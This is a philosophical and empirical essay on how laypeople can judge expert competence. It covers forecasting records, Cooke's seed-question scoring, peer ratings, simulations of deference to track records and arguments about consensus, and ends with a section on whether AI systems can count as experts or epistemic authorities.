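In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians acted as though a patient had pneumonia once the probability of pneumonia passed some threshold, which differed a great deal between physicians. Two doctors could therefore agree about a patient's chances and still make different recommendations. If our two cardiologists disagree in this way, comparing how well they predict strokes won't settle which of them to follow, because they may make the same predictions.

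Later evidence on the size of the errors is less favorable to practitioners. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a study in which practitioners read written cases and estimated how likely the patient was to have the disease, before and after a test. The table shows the estimates of attending physicians, which were closer to the evidence than those of residents or nurse practitioners.

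| Condition and test result | Physicians' estimate | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, positive x-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia, negative x-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

After a negative x-ray, the physicians were about as confident of pneumonia as they should have been after a positive one. Their estimates for breast cancer were about 6 to 17 times too high. Missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason to do further tests even when the probability is low, but it doesn't justify overestimating that probability.

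Written cases leave out things a doctor would notice in the room, so doctors may make smaller errors with real patients than they made in these studies. Both studies also compare doctors with the truth, not with laypeople. A patient who learned that her doctor overestimates the chance of pneumonia would still have no reason to think her own estimate would be better.

### Political experts and superforecasters

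The psychologist Philip Tetlock compiled the best-known record of expert failure. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with giving each answer the same probability, with simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past, and with the forecasts of educated people who weren't specialists in the region.

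On average, Tetlock's experts did little or no better than if they had assigned equal probabilities to every outcome, and the better extrapolation rules beat them. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), summarize the result by saying that experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also found that the experts the media sought most tended to be less accurate than the others, so a layperson who chose an expert by fame would have done slightly worse than one who chose at random.

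These are averages, and some people did better. Tetlock looked for them in a forecasting tournament on current events organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. His Good Judgment Project won the tournament. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the project picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary people by their accuracy, and in effect gave the other 98% no weight.

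With 3,000 people guessing, the top 2% would look impressive even if nobody had any skill. Their results the following year can help separate skill from luck. If their success were luck, about one of the 60 best forecasters would be among the top 60 again. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, which would be 42 of the 60.

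That is far too many to explain by luck, but individual skill may not explain all of it. The project put superforecasters into teams together, and sharing information with other very good forecasters probably improved their forecasts. The project's questions were also easier than many in Tetlock's book, since most were about events within the next year or so.

### A tournament about the end of the world

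Some of the most important forecasts concern events so distant that nobody can score them in time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to persuade each other, but neither changed its mind much.

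The organisers had also asked about nearer events, partly to see whether accuracy on these could help settle the argument. By mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, among the 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

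Both groups were experts compared with educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

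The near tie conceals large differences between subjects. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
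| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results aren't independent, because rapid progress in AI raises all four. If they were independent, what happened would be about 65 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they always rose together, the ratio would be under four. The specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

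The most accurate participants did not agree about the distant risks. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

The correlations show that good short-run forecasters are on both sides of the dispute in about the same proportions as bad ones, so a layperson can't settle it by siding with the good ones. Short-run accuracy may still be related to being right about the distant future, but nobody can measure that because nobody knows who is right about 2100. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, which may separate the participants better, but those answers won't establish who is right about 2100.

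### Where experience produces skill

It would help to know in advance which fields are like weather and which are like politics. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They think people can acquire skilled intuition only under two conditions:

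- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what happens next.
- People have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, such nurses could recognise infants who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Careful interviews uncovered a set of cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. (These nurses are awkward for anyone who defines experts by their ability to give strong justifications.)

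An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular because a good player can learn which bets are favourable, although she will lose many of them. Share prices don't count as regular, since any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends as much on the task as on the person. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and thought poorly of them. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields like physics and were impressed. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied. In his review, experts performed well in livestock judging, astronomy, test flying, chess, accounting and grain inspection, among others, and poorly in stockbroking,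 clinical psychology, college admissions, court judging and intelligence analysis. He thought experts did better at predictable tasks with good feedback, and when the thing they were judging did not change while they judged it.

James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well and professions in which they perform poorly, and physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Experts can therefore go beyond their competence without leaving their own profession, and a layperson who trusts an auditor about fraud because of his record with invoices overestimates how far that competence extends.

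The two conditions fit the records fairly well. Rain has valid cues, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Superforecasters answered questions about the near future and received regular scores, whereas Tetlock's earlier experts often had to wait years. Medicine is a harder case because, although Kahneman and Klein count it as fairly regular, a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia. That could explain why physicians could weigh symptoms and still be badly wrong about the overall numbers. They can learn the signs of pneumonia from textbooks and colleagues, but they can hardly become calibrated without finding out how often they were right.

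Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible" is less well supported. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have forecast the sex of those eggs. But they infer that the environment is unpredictable largely from the experts' failure to predict it, and if we judge environments that way, we can't use the theory to identify beforehand which experts will fail. We need an independent test of whether an environment is regular, such as whether a formula can predict outcomes in it. Simple extrapolations beat Tetlock's experts, which suggests that there was some regularity to find.

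Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. A formula can do well only if the field has some regularity. When the cues are weak, people have trouble finding them and apply them inconsistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time. So a field can be regular enough for a formula to predict well but not regular enough for a person to learn from experience.

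Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients, yet they would have given him an excellent track record.

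An expert's confidence can't replace a track record. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He felt just as sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

Most experts don't have a daily record of predictions, as a forecaster does. The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a way to create a track record in an afternoon. In his "classical model", each expert answers seed questions from her field. She doesn't know the answers, but the tester does or soon will. She also answers the target questions, the ones somebody needs answered. Her score on the seed questions determines how much weight her answers to the target questions get. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the method was a key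 aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat.

For each quantity the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Suppose Petra and Luis each answer ten seed questions, and the true values fall as follows:

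| | Lowest band | Second band | Third band | Highest band | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Petra | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Luis | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Petra's ranges missed one true value in ten, as they should. Luis's missed six. To turn this into a score, let *n* be the number of true values in a band and *e* the expected number, and add up over the four bands:

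*T* = 2 × sum of *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

An empty band adds nothing, so Petra's total is 2 × [ln(1/0.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + 5 ln(5/4.5)], or about 1.5. Luis's is about 15.0. Statisticians compare *T* with a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, to get the p-value, which is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. It is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance.

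An expert can't get the highest score by giving enormous ranges. If all ten true values fell in the two middle bands, five in each, the p-value would be 0.55, lower than Petra's, because about one value in ten ought to fall outside. But enormous ranges would still do quite well, so Cooke adds a second score for how informative the ranges are. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *p* is a band's probability and *r* is the share of this interval that the band covers, then:

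Information = sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100, and Petra typically says 20, 50 and 80 while Luis says 40, 50 and 60. Her information score is about 0.23 and his is about 1.15, five times as high. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information, which gives Petra 0.68 × 0.23, or about 0.15, and Luis 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. She gets about 99% of the weight. In practice Luis may get none, because the analyst usually excludes experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, chosen so that the weighted average of the remaining experts' answers scores as well as possible on the seeds.

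Accuracy dominates the scoring by design, so experts can't make up for being wrong by being precise. Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation* that information scores, which measure precision, typically differ within a panel by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

### How experts do on them

In the same paper, Colson and Cooke examine 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects that included invasive fish and volcanic eruptions. Of the 320 experts, all established in their fields, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. If everyone's probabilities had been exactly right, we would expect about 16 of the 320 to score below 0.05 by chance, but 233 did. Still, about two thirds of the studies had at least two experts who scored above 0.05.

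These figures probably make experts look somewhat worse than they are, because the p-value assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions for forecasts of future changes. If a poor harvest had pushed up several prices in one year, an expert who had not foreseen that single event would have missed several answers.

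Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts answering strongly related questions and found that the usual score put as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, when it should have put 5% there. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions contain no more information than about 15 independent ones.

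However, related questions can't easily explain scores below 0.0001. Luis also erred three times too low and three times too high, which we would expect if his ranges were too narrow, but not if a single event had surprised him.

### Do good scores on some seeds predict good scores on others?

In 2017 Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights as ways of combining a panel's answers. Cooke's weights had the better combined score in 32 of the 33 studies. That isn't very impressive, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier comparisons, and adds that judging the method by the formula it uses to set its weights may automatically favour it.

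A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and leave two for the test. Colson and Cooke averaged over all such splits in each study. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. On average, their combined score was about 1.4 times that of equal weights, down from 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

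On questions they hadn't seen, the weighted panels were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones, but their combined score was higher because their answers were about twice as informative. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, left out one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to any method that learns from results. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined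 forecast is 50%. But if we leave out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the weighted forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. If we leave out one of the heads instead, it gives heads only a 32% chance, so the weighted forecast for the missing toss is always worse than 50%.

This seems a good explanation of part of the disagreement. Weighting also has some support from a measure that Cooke's method doesn't use. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split in 62 studies, and the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of 75 million predictions. The 75 million predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeatedly use the same few hundred experts' answers.

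### Do seed questions resemble the real ones?

All of these tests use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on other seed questions. Researchers have rarely been able to test predictions on the target questions, because people ask experts about those precisely when they can't find out the answers.

Some evidence suggests that the subject of the seed questions matters a great deal. In an experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both accuracy and information. But experts do no better than other people on general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, and Colson and Cooke say that experts' answers to such questions don't predict how they do in their own field. So the method rewards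 more than a general skill at stating probabilities, and an analyst who chose seed questions from outside the experts' field could give most of the weight to the wrong expert.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) distinguishes between seed questions, which are used to score experts' accuracy, in the same field as the target question and those in an adjacent field. It also treats seed questions about the future as better than those about the past. An expert forecasting next year's food prices may half remember last year's, so a question about last year's prices could test her memory instead of her ability to forecast.

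Even a seed question from the right field can test the wrong skill. If Kahneman and Klein are right that experts are usually skilled at only some of the tasks in their field, a forecaster's score on rain will be a poor guide to their skill at forecasting hail. Colson and Cooke accept that the weights given to experts are only as credible as the seed questions, and that people who doubt the questions will reject the weights.

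Their main example shows how much seed questions can differ from target questions. Researchers wanted to know how much damage had been done in the Great Lakes by invasive species that ships brought in through the St. Lawrence Seaway. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed, before the official figures came out. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. The panel's median estimate of the annual loss to sport fishing was $106 million, with a 5% chance that it was over $800 million.

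The seed questions were recent, specific and about the right lakes, so it seems sensible to prefer the two experts who did well on them to the seven who didn't. But the experts also had to estimate what the 2006 figures would have been if the seaway had never opened. That requires knowing what the missing species would have done as well as how many fish there are, and nobody can ever check those estimates by counting fish, because the seaway did open.

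## From experts who have been tested to experts who have not

Few experts have answered seed questions or had their forecasts scored, and a patient will probably never see a record for either of her cardiologists. Goldman thinks the records that do exist can still help her, because a layperson can infer that people trained by proven experts have comparable information and methods. She can also use the proven experts as meta-experts by asking them who else is good. He hopes a few checked records could support trust in a much wider group of experts, and then make it reasonable to count how many of them agree.

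### Trainees and recommendations

The inference to trainees assumes that experts can pass on what they know. Goldman admits in a footnote that some experts teach better than others, put in more effort, or set stricter standards for qualifying. The nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them, but couldn't at first say how, would have had trouble teaching others to do it. Losses can also compound from one generation of students to the next. If 80% of a real expert's students become experts and other teachers produce none, only 64% of the second generation will be experts, and 41% of the fourth. A profession can prevent this by failing weak students, so a layperson needs to know about the examinations as well as the teachers.

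A layperson who asks proven experts for recommendations assumes that people who are good at a job can tell who else is good at it. This is plausible for scientists who judge colleagues' claims by their own opinions. But judging a colleague is a different task from treating a patient, and a cardiologist may rarely learn how her colleagues' patients fared. Suppose that half the cardiologists in a city are good, and that a proven expert would recommend 90% of the good ones and 30% of the others. A cardiologist she recommends has a 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, chance of being good. If she would recommend 60% of both groups, perhaps because she likes most of her colleagues, the chance stays at 50%, so her recommendation provides no information about whether a cardiologist is good.

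### How well experts judge one another

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured how well experts can predict their own and one another's performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and other life sciences. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then each privately rated from 0 to 10 how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would do on a test. The test had five to ten factual questions from their field, with answers taken from sources such as unpublished results. Participants answered once, usually discussed one another's answers, and then answered again.

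Participants agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their average rating from others was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement was high even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for about a minute. Years of experience predicted the ratings most consistently, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

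The ratings predicted accuracy much less well. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher ratings gave more accurate answers.

| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
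| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the groups were small and most of the correlations are positive. Weighted by workshop size, the correlations from the six workshops average just under 0.2 in both rounds, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.37. With a correlation of 0.2, the more highly rated of two people would be more accurate about 56% of the time. So reputation was a poor guide to accuracy, as Burgman and colleagues conclude, but perhaps not a useless one. They also conclude that qualifications and experience were poor guides, though the correlations they report compare these only with the ratings, not with accuracy.

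Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but only a test could have identified that person. Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. After discussion, the average of the group's answers was about as accurate as the most highly rated person's answers, or more accurate, except in the risk analysis workshop, where that person was slightly more accurate.

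This isn't quite a test of Goldman's proposal, because everybody did the rating, not just people who had proved accurate. The most accurate participants may have been better judges of the others.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test of 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 18 people whom other participants had recommended did not do clearly better than those recruited in other ways. Age, title, employer and past experience giving expert advice on the reef made no clear difference either. The 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the other 22, but that was one difference among at least 21 comparisons, so it may be luck.

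A layperson may learn more from a very short test than from a credential. *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post, summarises a study in which experts and undergraduates predicted how people would perform in an experiment. Individual experts did slightly better than individual undergraduates, but the averaged predictions of five undergraduates had a typical error of 115, compared with 169 for a single expert. Once the researchers knew how well someone had answered one simple prediction question, knowing whether that person was an expert added little.

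### When everyone follows the best records

If experts judge each other badly because they go by experience and manner, publishing everyone's track record might seem to be the cure. Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer simulation to argue that it can make things worse. Her simulated scientists, or agents, are trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round, every agent does the following:

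1. The agent tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs, with some random error. The typical size of the error is fixed for each agent, at between 0 and 0.2 for the probability of each possibility, so some agents are reliably better than others.
2. The agent receives a Brier score for the probability of heads that it gave before the toss. Everyone can see everyone's average score so far.
3. The agent picks the others with the best averages as its informants. The choosiest agents consult only the top 5%, and the least choosy consult the top half.
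4. The agent averages its informants' beliefs from the previous round, without seeing their tosses, and mixes the average with its own:

New belief = *c* × own belief + (1 − *c*) × informants' average belief

Each agent has a fixed weight *c*, a random number between 0 and 1. For comparison, Huang also ran a version in which *c* is 1 for every agent, so agents still rank each other but ignore what the others believe. She measured how accurate the agents' beliefs about the coin were and how strongly accuracy correlated with an agent's standing in the network of who consults whom, averaging over 600 runs of 100 rounds each. A high correlation means that the community recognises its real experts.

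When agents ignored each other's beliefs, this correlation started near zero and grew as the records lengthened. When agents listened to the best scorers, the correlation stayed much weaker, and the agents' beliefs were less accurate on average than if they had worked alone. This happened even though every record was complete, public and correctly scored.

Huang attributes this to early luck followed by imitation. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and one agent always predicts 80% while another always predicts 60%. After five tosses each, the agent who predicts 60% has the better record about 25% of the time, and after 50 tosses, still about 12% of the time. Inaccurate agents who get lucky early attract followers, and their errors spread.

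Longer records can't undo the damage then, because by that point everyone believes nearly the same thing. If the true figure were 70%, an agent who said 70% would beat one who said 72% by only 0.0004 per toss on average. Each would need more than 400,000 tosses for the better agent to have even an 84% chance of being ahead.

Two changes helped. In the "more patience" version, agents ignored each other for the first 50 rounds. Accuracy rose sharply once they began to listen, and the community recognised its experts as well as the isolated agents did, but became worse at this as opinions converged. In the "less monopoly" version, half the agents chose their informants at random. Both measures improved because opinions stayed more varied. The improvement was modest because some agents listened to others with poor records. Both changes are hard to apply in practice, since many fields produce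 too few predictions to wait for 50 of them, and individual scientists have little reason to consult people who have usually been wrong.

The model is simple, and some of its assumptions favour the pessimistic result. Agents never learn how much to rely on others, so a careless agent may go on trusting itself while a careful one copies its neighbours. Huang describes a rival model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and how many others to consult. In that model, the most reliable agents eventually do the research and the rest listen to them. Failing to pick out the best agent also matters less when everybody's beliefs are similar. But the lower accuracy is still a loss, and the simulation gives a layperson a good reason to prefer records that experts built up before they started listening to each other.

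### When agreement adds something

Goldman shows when a layperson who has no track record for either of two experts should not choose between them by counting how many others agree with each. Suppose an expert believes a certain kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A layperson who starts out undecided about such a claim should become 80% confident in it when she hears that the expert believes it. How much more confident a second expert's agreement should make her depends on how that second expert reached his opinion.

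| How the second expert forms his opinion | Chance he agrees if the claim is true | Chance he agrees if it is false | Her confidence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| He copies the first expert | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| He copies her on a random 40% of claims and otherwise stays silent | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| He checks her reasons and finds some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| He works independently and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 94% |

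A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru and ten devoted followers therefore count as one person, and two independent experts of the same quality should outweigh all eleven. The philosopher John Pollock suggested assuming that experts are independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person.

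Coady (2006) argues in *When experts disagree* that a follower's opinion can count as evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her history all believe her forecast, their agreement is some evidence that she is reliable, because they may be good judges of forecasters even if they know nothing about the weather.

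In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a good way to settle this, which is to ask whether we could have predicted the second person's opinion with certainty from the first person's. Suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after considering whether she is good at logic. If we didn't know what he would conclude about her, we learn from his copying that he trusts her, which is a reason to trust her more. If we already knew that he trusted her, his copied answer gives us no further reason to believe her. So Coady is right that followers can supply evidence about the person they follow, and Goldman is right that their repeating that person's answer is not further evidence.

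Opinions can also fail to be independent even when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who all judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One woman instead judges by its head movements, which is an equally reliable method. If she says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an observer should be 50% confident in each answer.

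The ratings in Burgman's workshops may not have been independent. If everyone rated a person highly because she mentioned 30 years of experience, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's reading of her CV. For the same reason, a patient who wants a third opinion on her heartbeat would do best to ask a cardiologist who trained somewhere else and hasn't heard what the first two said.

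### Membership of a well-run science

Grundmann doubts that there are enough readable track records to support this kind of trust, and relies on agreement among experts instead. He recognizes that this may be circular, since a layperson can't count the experts on each side until she knows who the experts are. And agreement among people in general is no sign of truth, because they may all share a bias.

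His solution starts with an institution. He thinks a layperson can treat the members of a scientific community as experts in a minimal sense if the community works properly. It must admit only trained or talented people, be open to different views and methods, have strong competition, reward critical thinking, aim at truth, and settle questions by agreement among independent judges. The layperson can then side with the majority view. She should stop trusting the community if she learns that it has broken these rules, as Soviet biology did when it followed Trofim Lysenko.

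This leads to a sensible judgment in the German dispute over nitrogen oxides. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler and his opponent were both professors, and 113 other people, mostly doctors, had signed Köhler's paper. A viewer who counted titles or signatures could easily have sided with him. But Grundmann points out that anyone could have learned online that Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched nitrogen oxides, that his opponent had, and that most researchers agreed with his opponent.

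It is less clear that he has escaped the circle. He says it "seems likely" that laypeople know science selects competent people, but its rules don't guarantee that it does. A community of astrologers could hold hard examinations, argue fiercely and sincerely seek the truth, and still be wrong. A layperson needs some sign that the people who pass through the institution give true answers, and track records can provide it.

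A layperson doesn't need to check every expert's record. Suppose she has seen the work of 30 licensed electricians, chosen roughly at random, and all of it was sound. If one licensed electrician in ten did bad work, she would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing 30 good jobs in a row. She therefore has good reason to trust a licensed electrician she has never tested. This combines Goldman's and Grundmann's proposals, because the records she checked are evidence that the licence is reliable, and the licence is evidence that the untested electrician is competent. The inference assumes that the untested electricians resemble the ones she saw and that bad wiring shows up quickly.

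The method works well for deciding whether to trust a profession, but not for choosing between its members. Our two cardiologists hold the same licence, so even if the licence is a good sign of competence, it gives the patient no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Can laypeople only extend the trust they already have?

Levy thinks none of this can give trust a foundation. In his view, people use credentials, consensus and funding to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust their professors, and someone who trusts a group of climate sceptics will trust the experts it honours. Both use the same criteria, and telling the second person to apply them more carefully wouldn't help. Experts on both sides often have impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, whom Levy names as an ally of the industry-backed campaigns against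 climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Levy also argues that a layperson who chooses between disagreeing experts does much the same thing as an epistemic trespasser such as Linus Pauling. To decide whether a consensus is independent enough, for example, she would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. A biologist properly accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and papers may have hundreds of authors who can't replicate each other's work. An outsider can't easily tell this healthy dependence from the groupthink that climate sceptics allege. Levy says laypeople can hardly expect to do better than experts if experts are unreliable when they judge other fields.

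This is a strong argument against counting heads, and Goldman would accept much of it, since he thinks laypeople often can't tell how independent experts are. It is weaker as an argument against every way of choosing between experts. Someone can compare two forecasters' predictions with the rain without practising meteorology or knowing how meteorologists should rely on each other. Levy himself mentions a whole field's bad track record as a clear sign that the field is corrupt. If outsiders can sometimes recognise a bad record, they should sometimes be able to recognise a good one.

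People can also extend trust well or badly. A layperson who has checked 30 electricians and trusts the next one has better grounds than someone who trusts an expert because a friend's favourite website praised the expert. Levy accepts that extending trust adds some value, but he thinks it rarely helps people who began by trusting the wrong sources. He seems right about climate change, where sceptics distrust the temperature records themselves.

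Levy therefore wants to change the signals that laypeople receive instead of teaching them to choose. When trade grew too large for buyers and sellers to know each other, governments passed laws, and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges, which made strangers safer to deal with. He wants similar arrangements to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts easier to notice than charlatans. But whoever runs these arrangements must first decide which sources are reliable, and Levy recognises that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse that power. Publishing experts' dated predictions with the results would give them less power to abuse, because people who trust different institutions could still check the same predictions.

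## Checking the competence of AI systems without technical skill

A patient who can't choose between two cardiologists may also put her question to an AI system. Such systems answer questions on almost every subject, so if enough of their answers are true, they count as unusually broad experts under the power definition. Some philosophers think that true answers, however many, aren't enough to make a system an expert.

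### Can a machine be an expert?

Philosophers wrote most definitions of an expert with people in mind. Goldman's TL1 counts beliefs, and on most accounts testifying requires an intention to communicate. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that today's AI systems have neither beliefs nor intentions. Rico Hauswald avoids this problem by redefining epistemic authority. In Bell's summary, Hauswald counts anything as an authority if it gives a person indications of the truth so strong that she should believe them. Bell replies that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age.

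Defining expertise as superior epistemic power avoids this difficulty. A tree's rings have little of this power, because they can be used to answer only one question about one tree, out of all the questions about trees. Since this power is measured by the number of questions answered, an AI system can have a great deal of it whether or not it believes anything.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. But they allow that a person who uses an AI system well can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid may be an expert.

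We have more evidence about whether AI systems understand than we did in 2024. One problem in a recent physics test required systems to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as Denny the ski instructor might have. The best system adapted the calculation and got the right answer, which we would take as a sign of understanding in a student. This doesn't prove that the system understands physics in every sense Ferrario and his colleagues have in mind, but a layperson looking for a good source can leave that question open.

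Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also leave the question open. They say that comparing AI systems with experts only requires claiming that the systems can be epistemic authorities, and they think something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise uses Jäger's relative notion of authority, which needs no absolute threshold.

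Lange thinks users should normally defer to an AI system with a proven advantage over them, but should hold back in four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- The system shows bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

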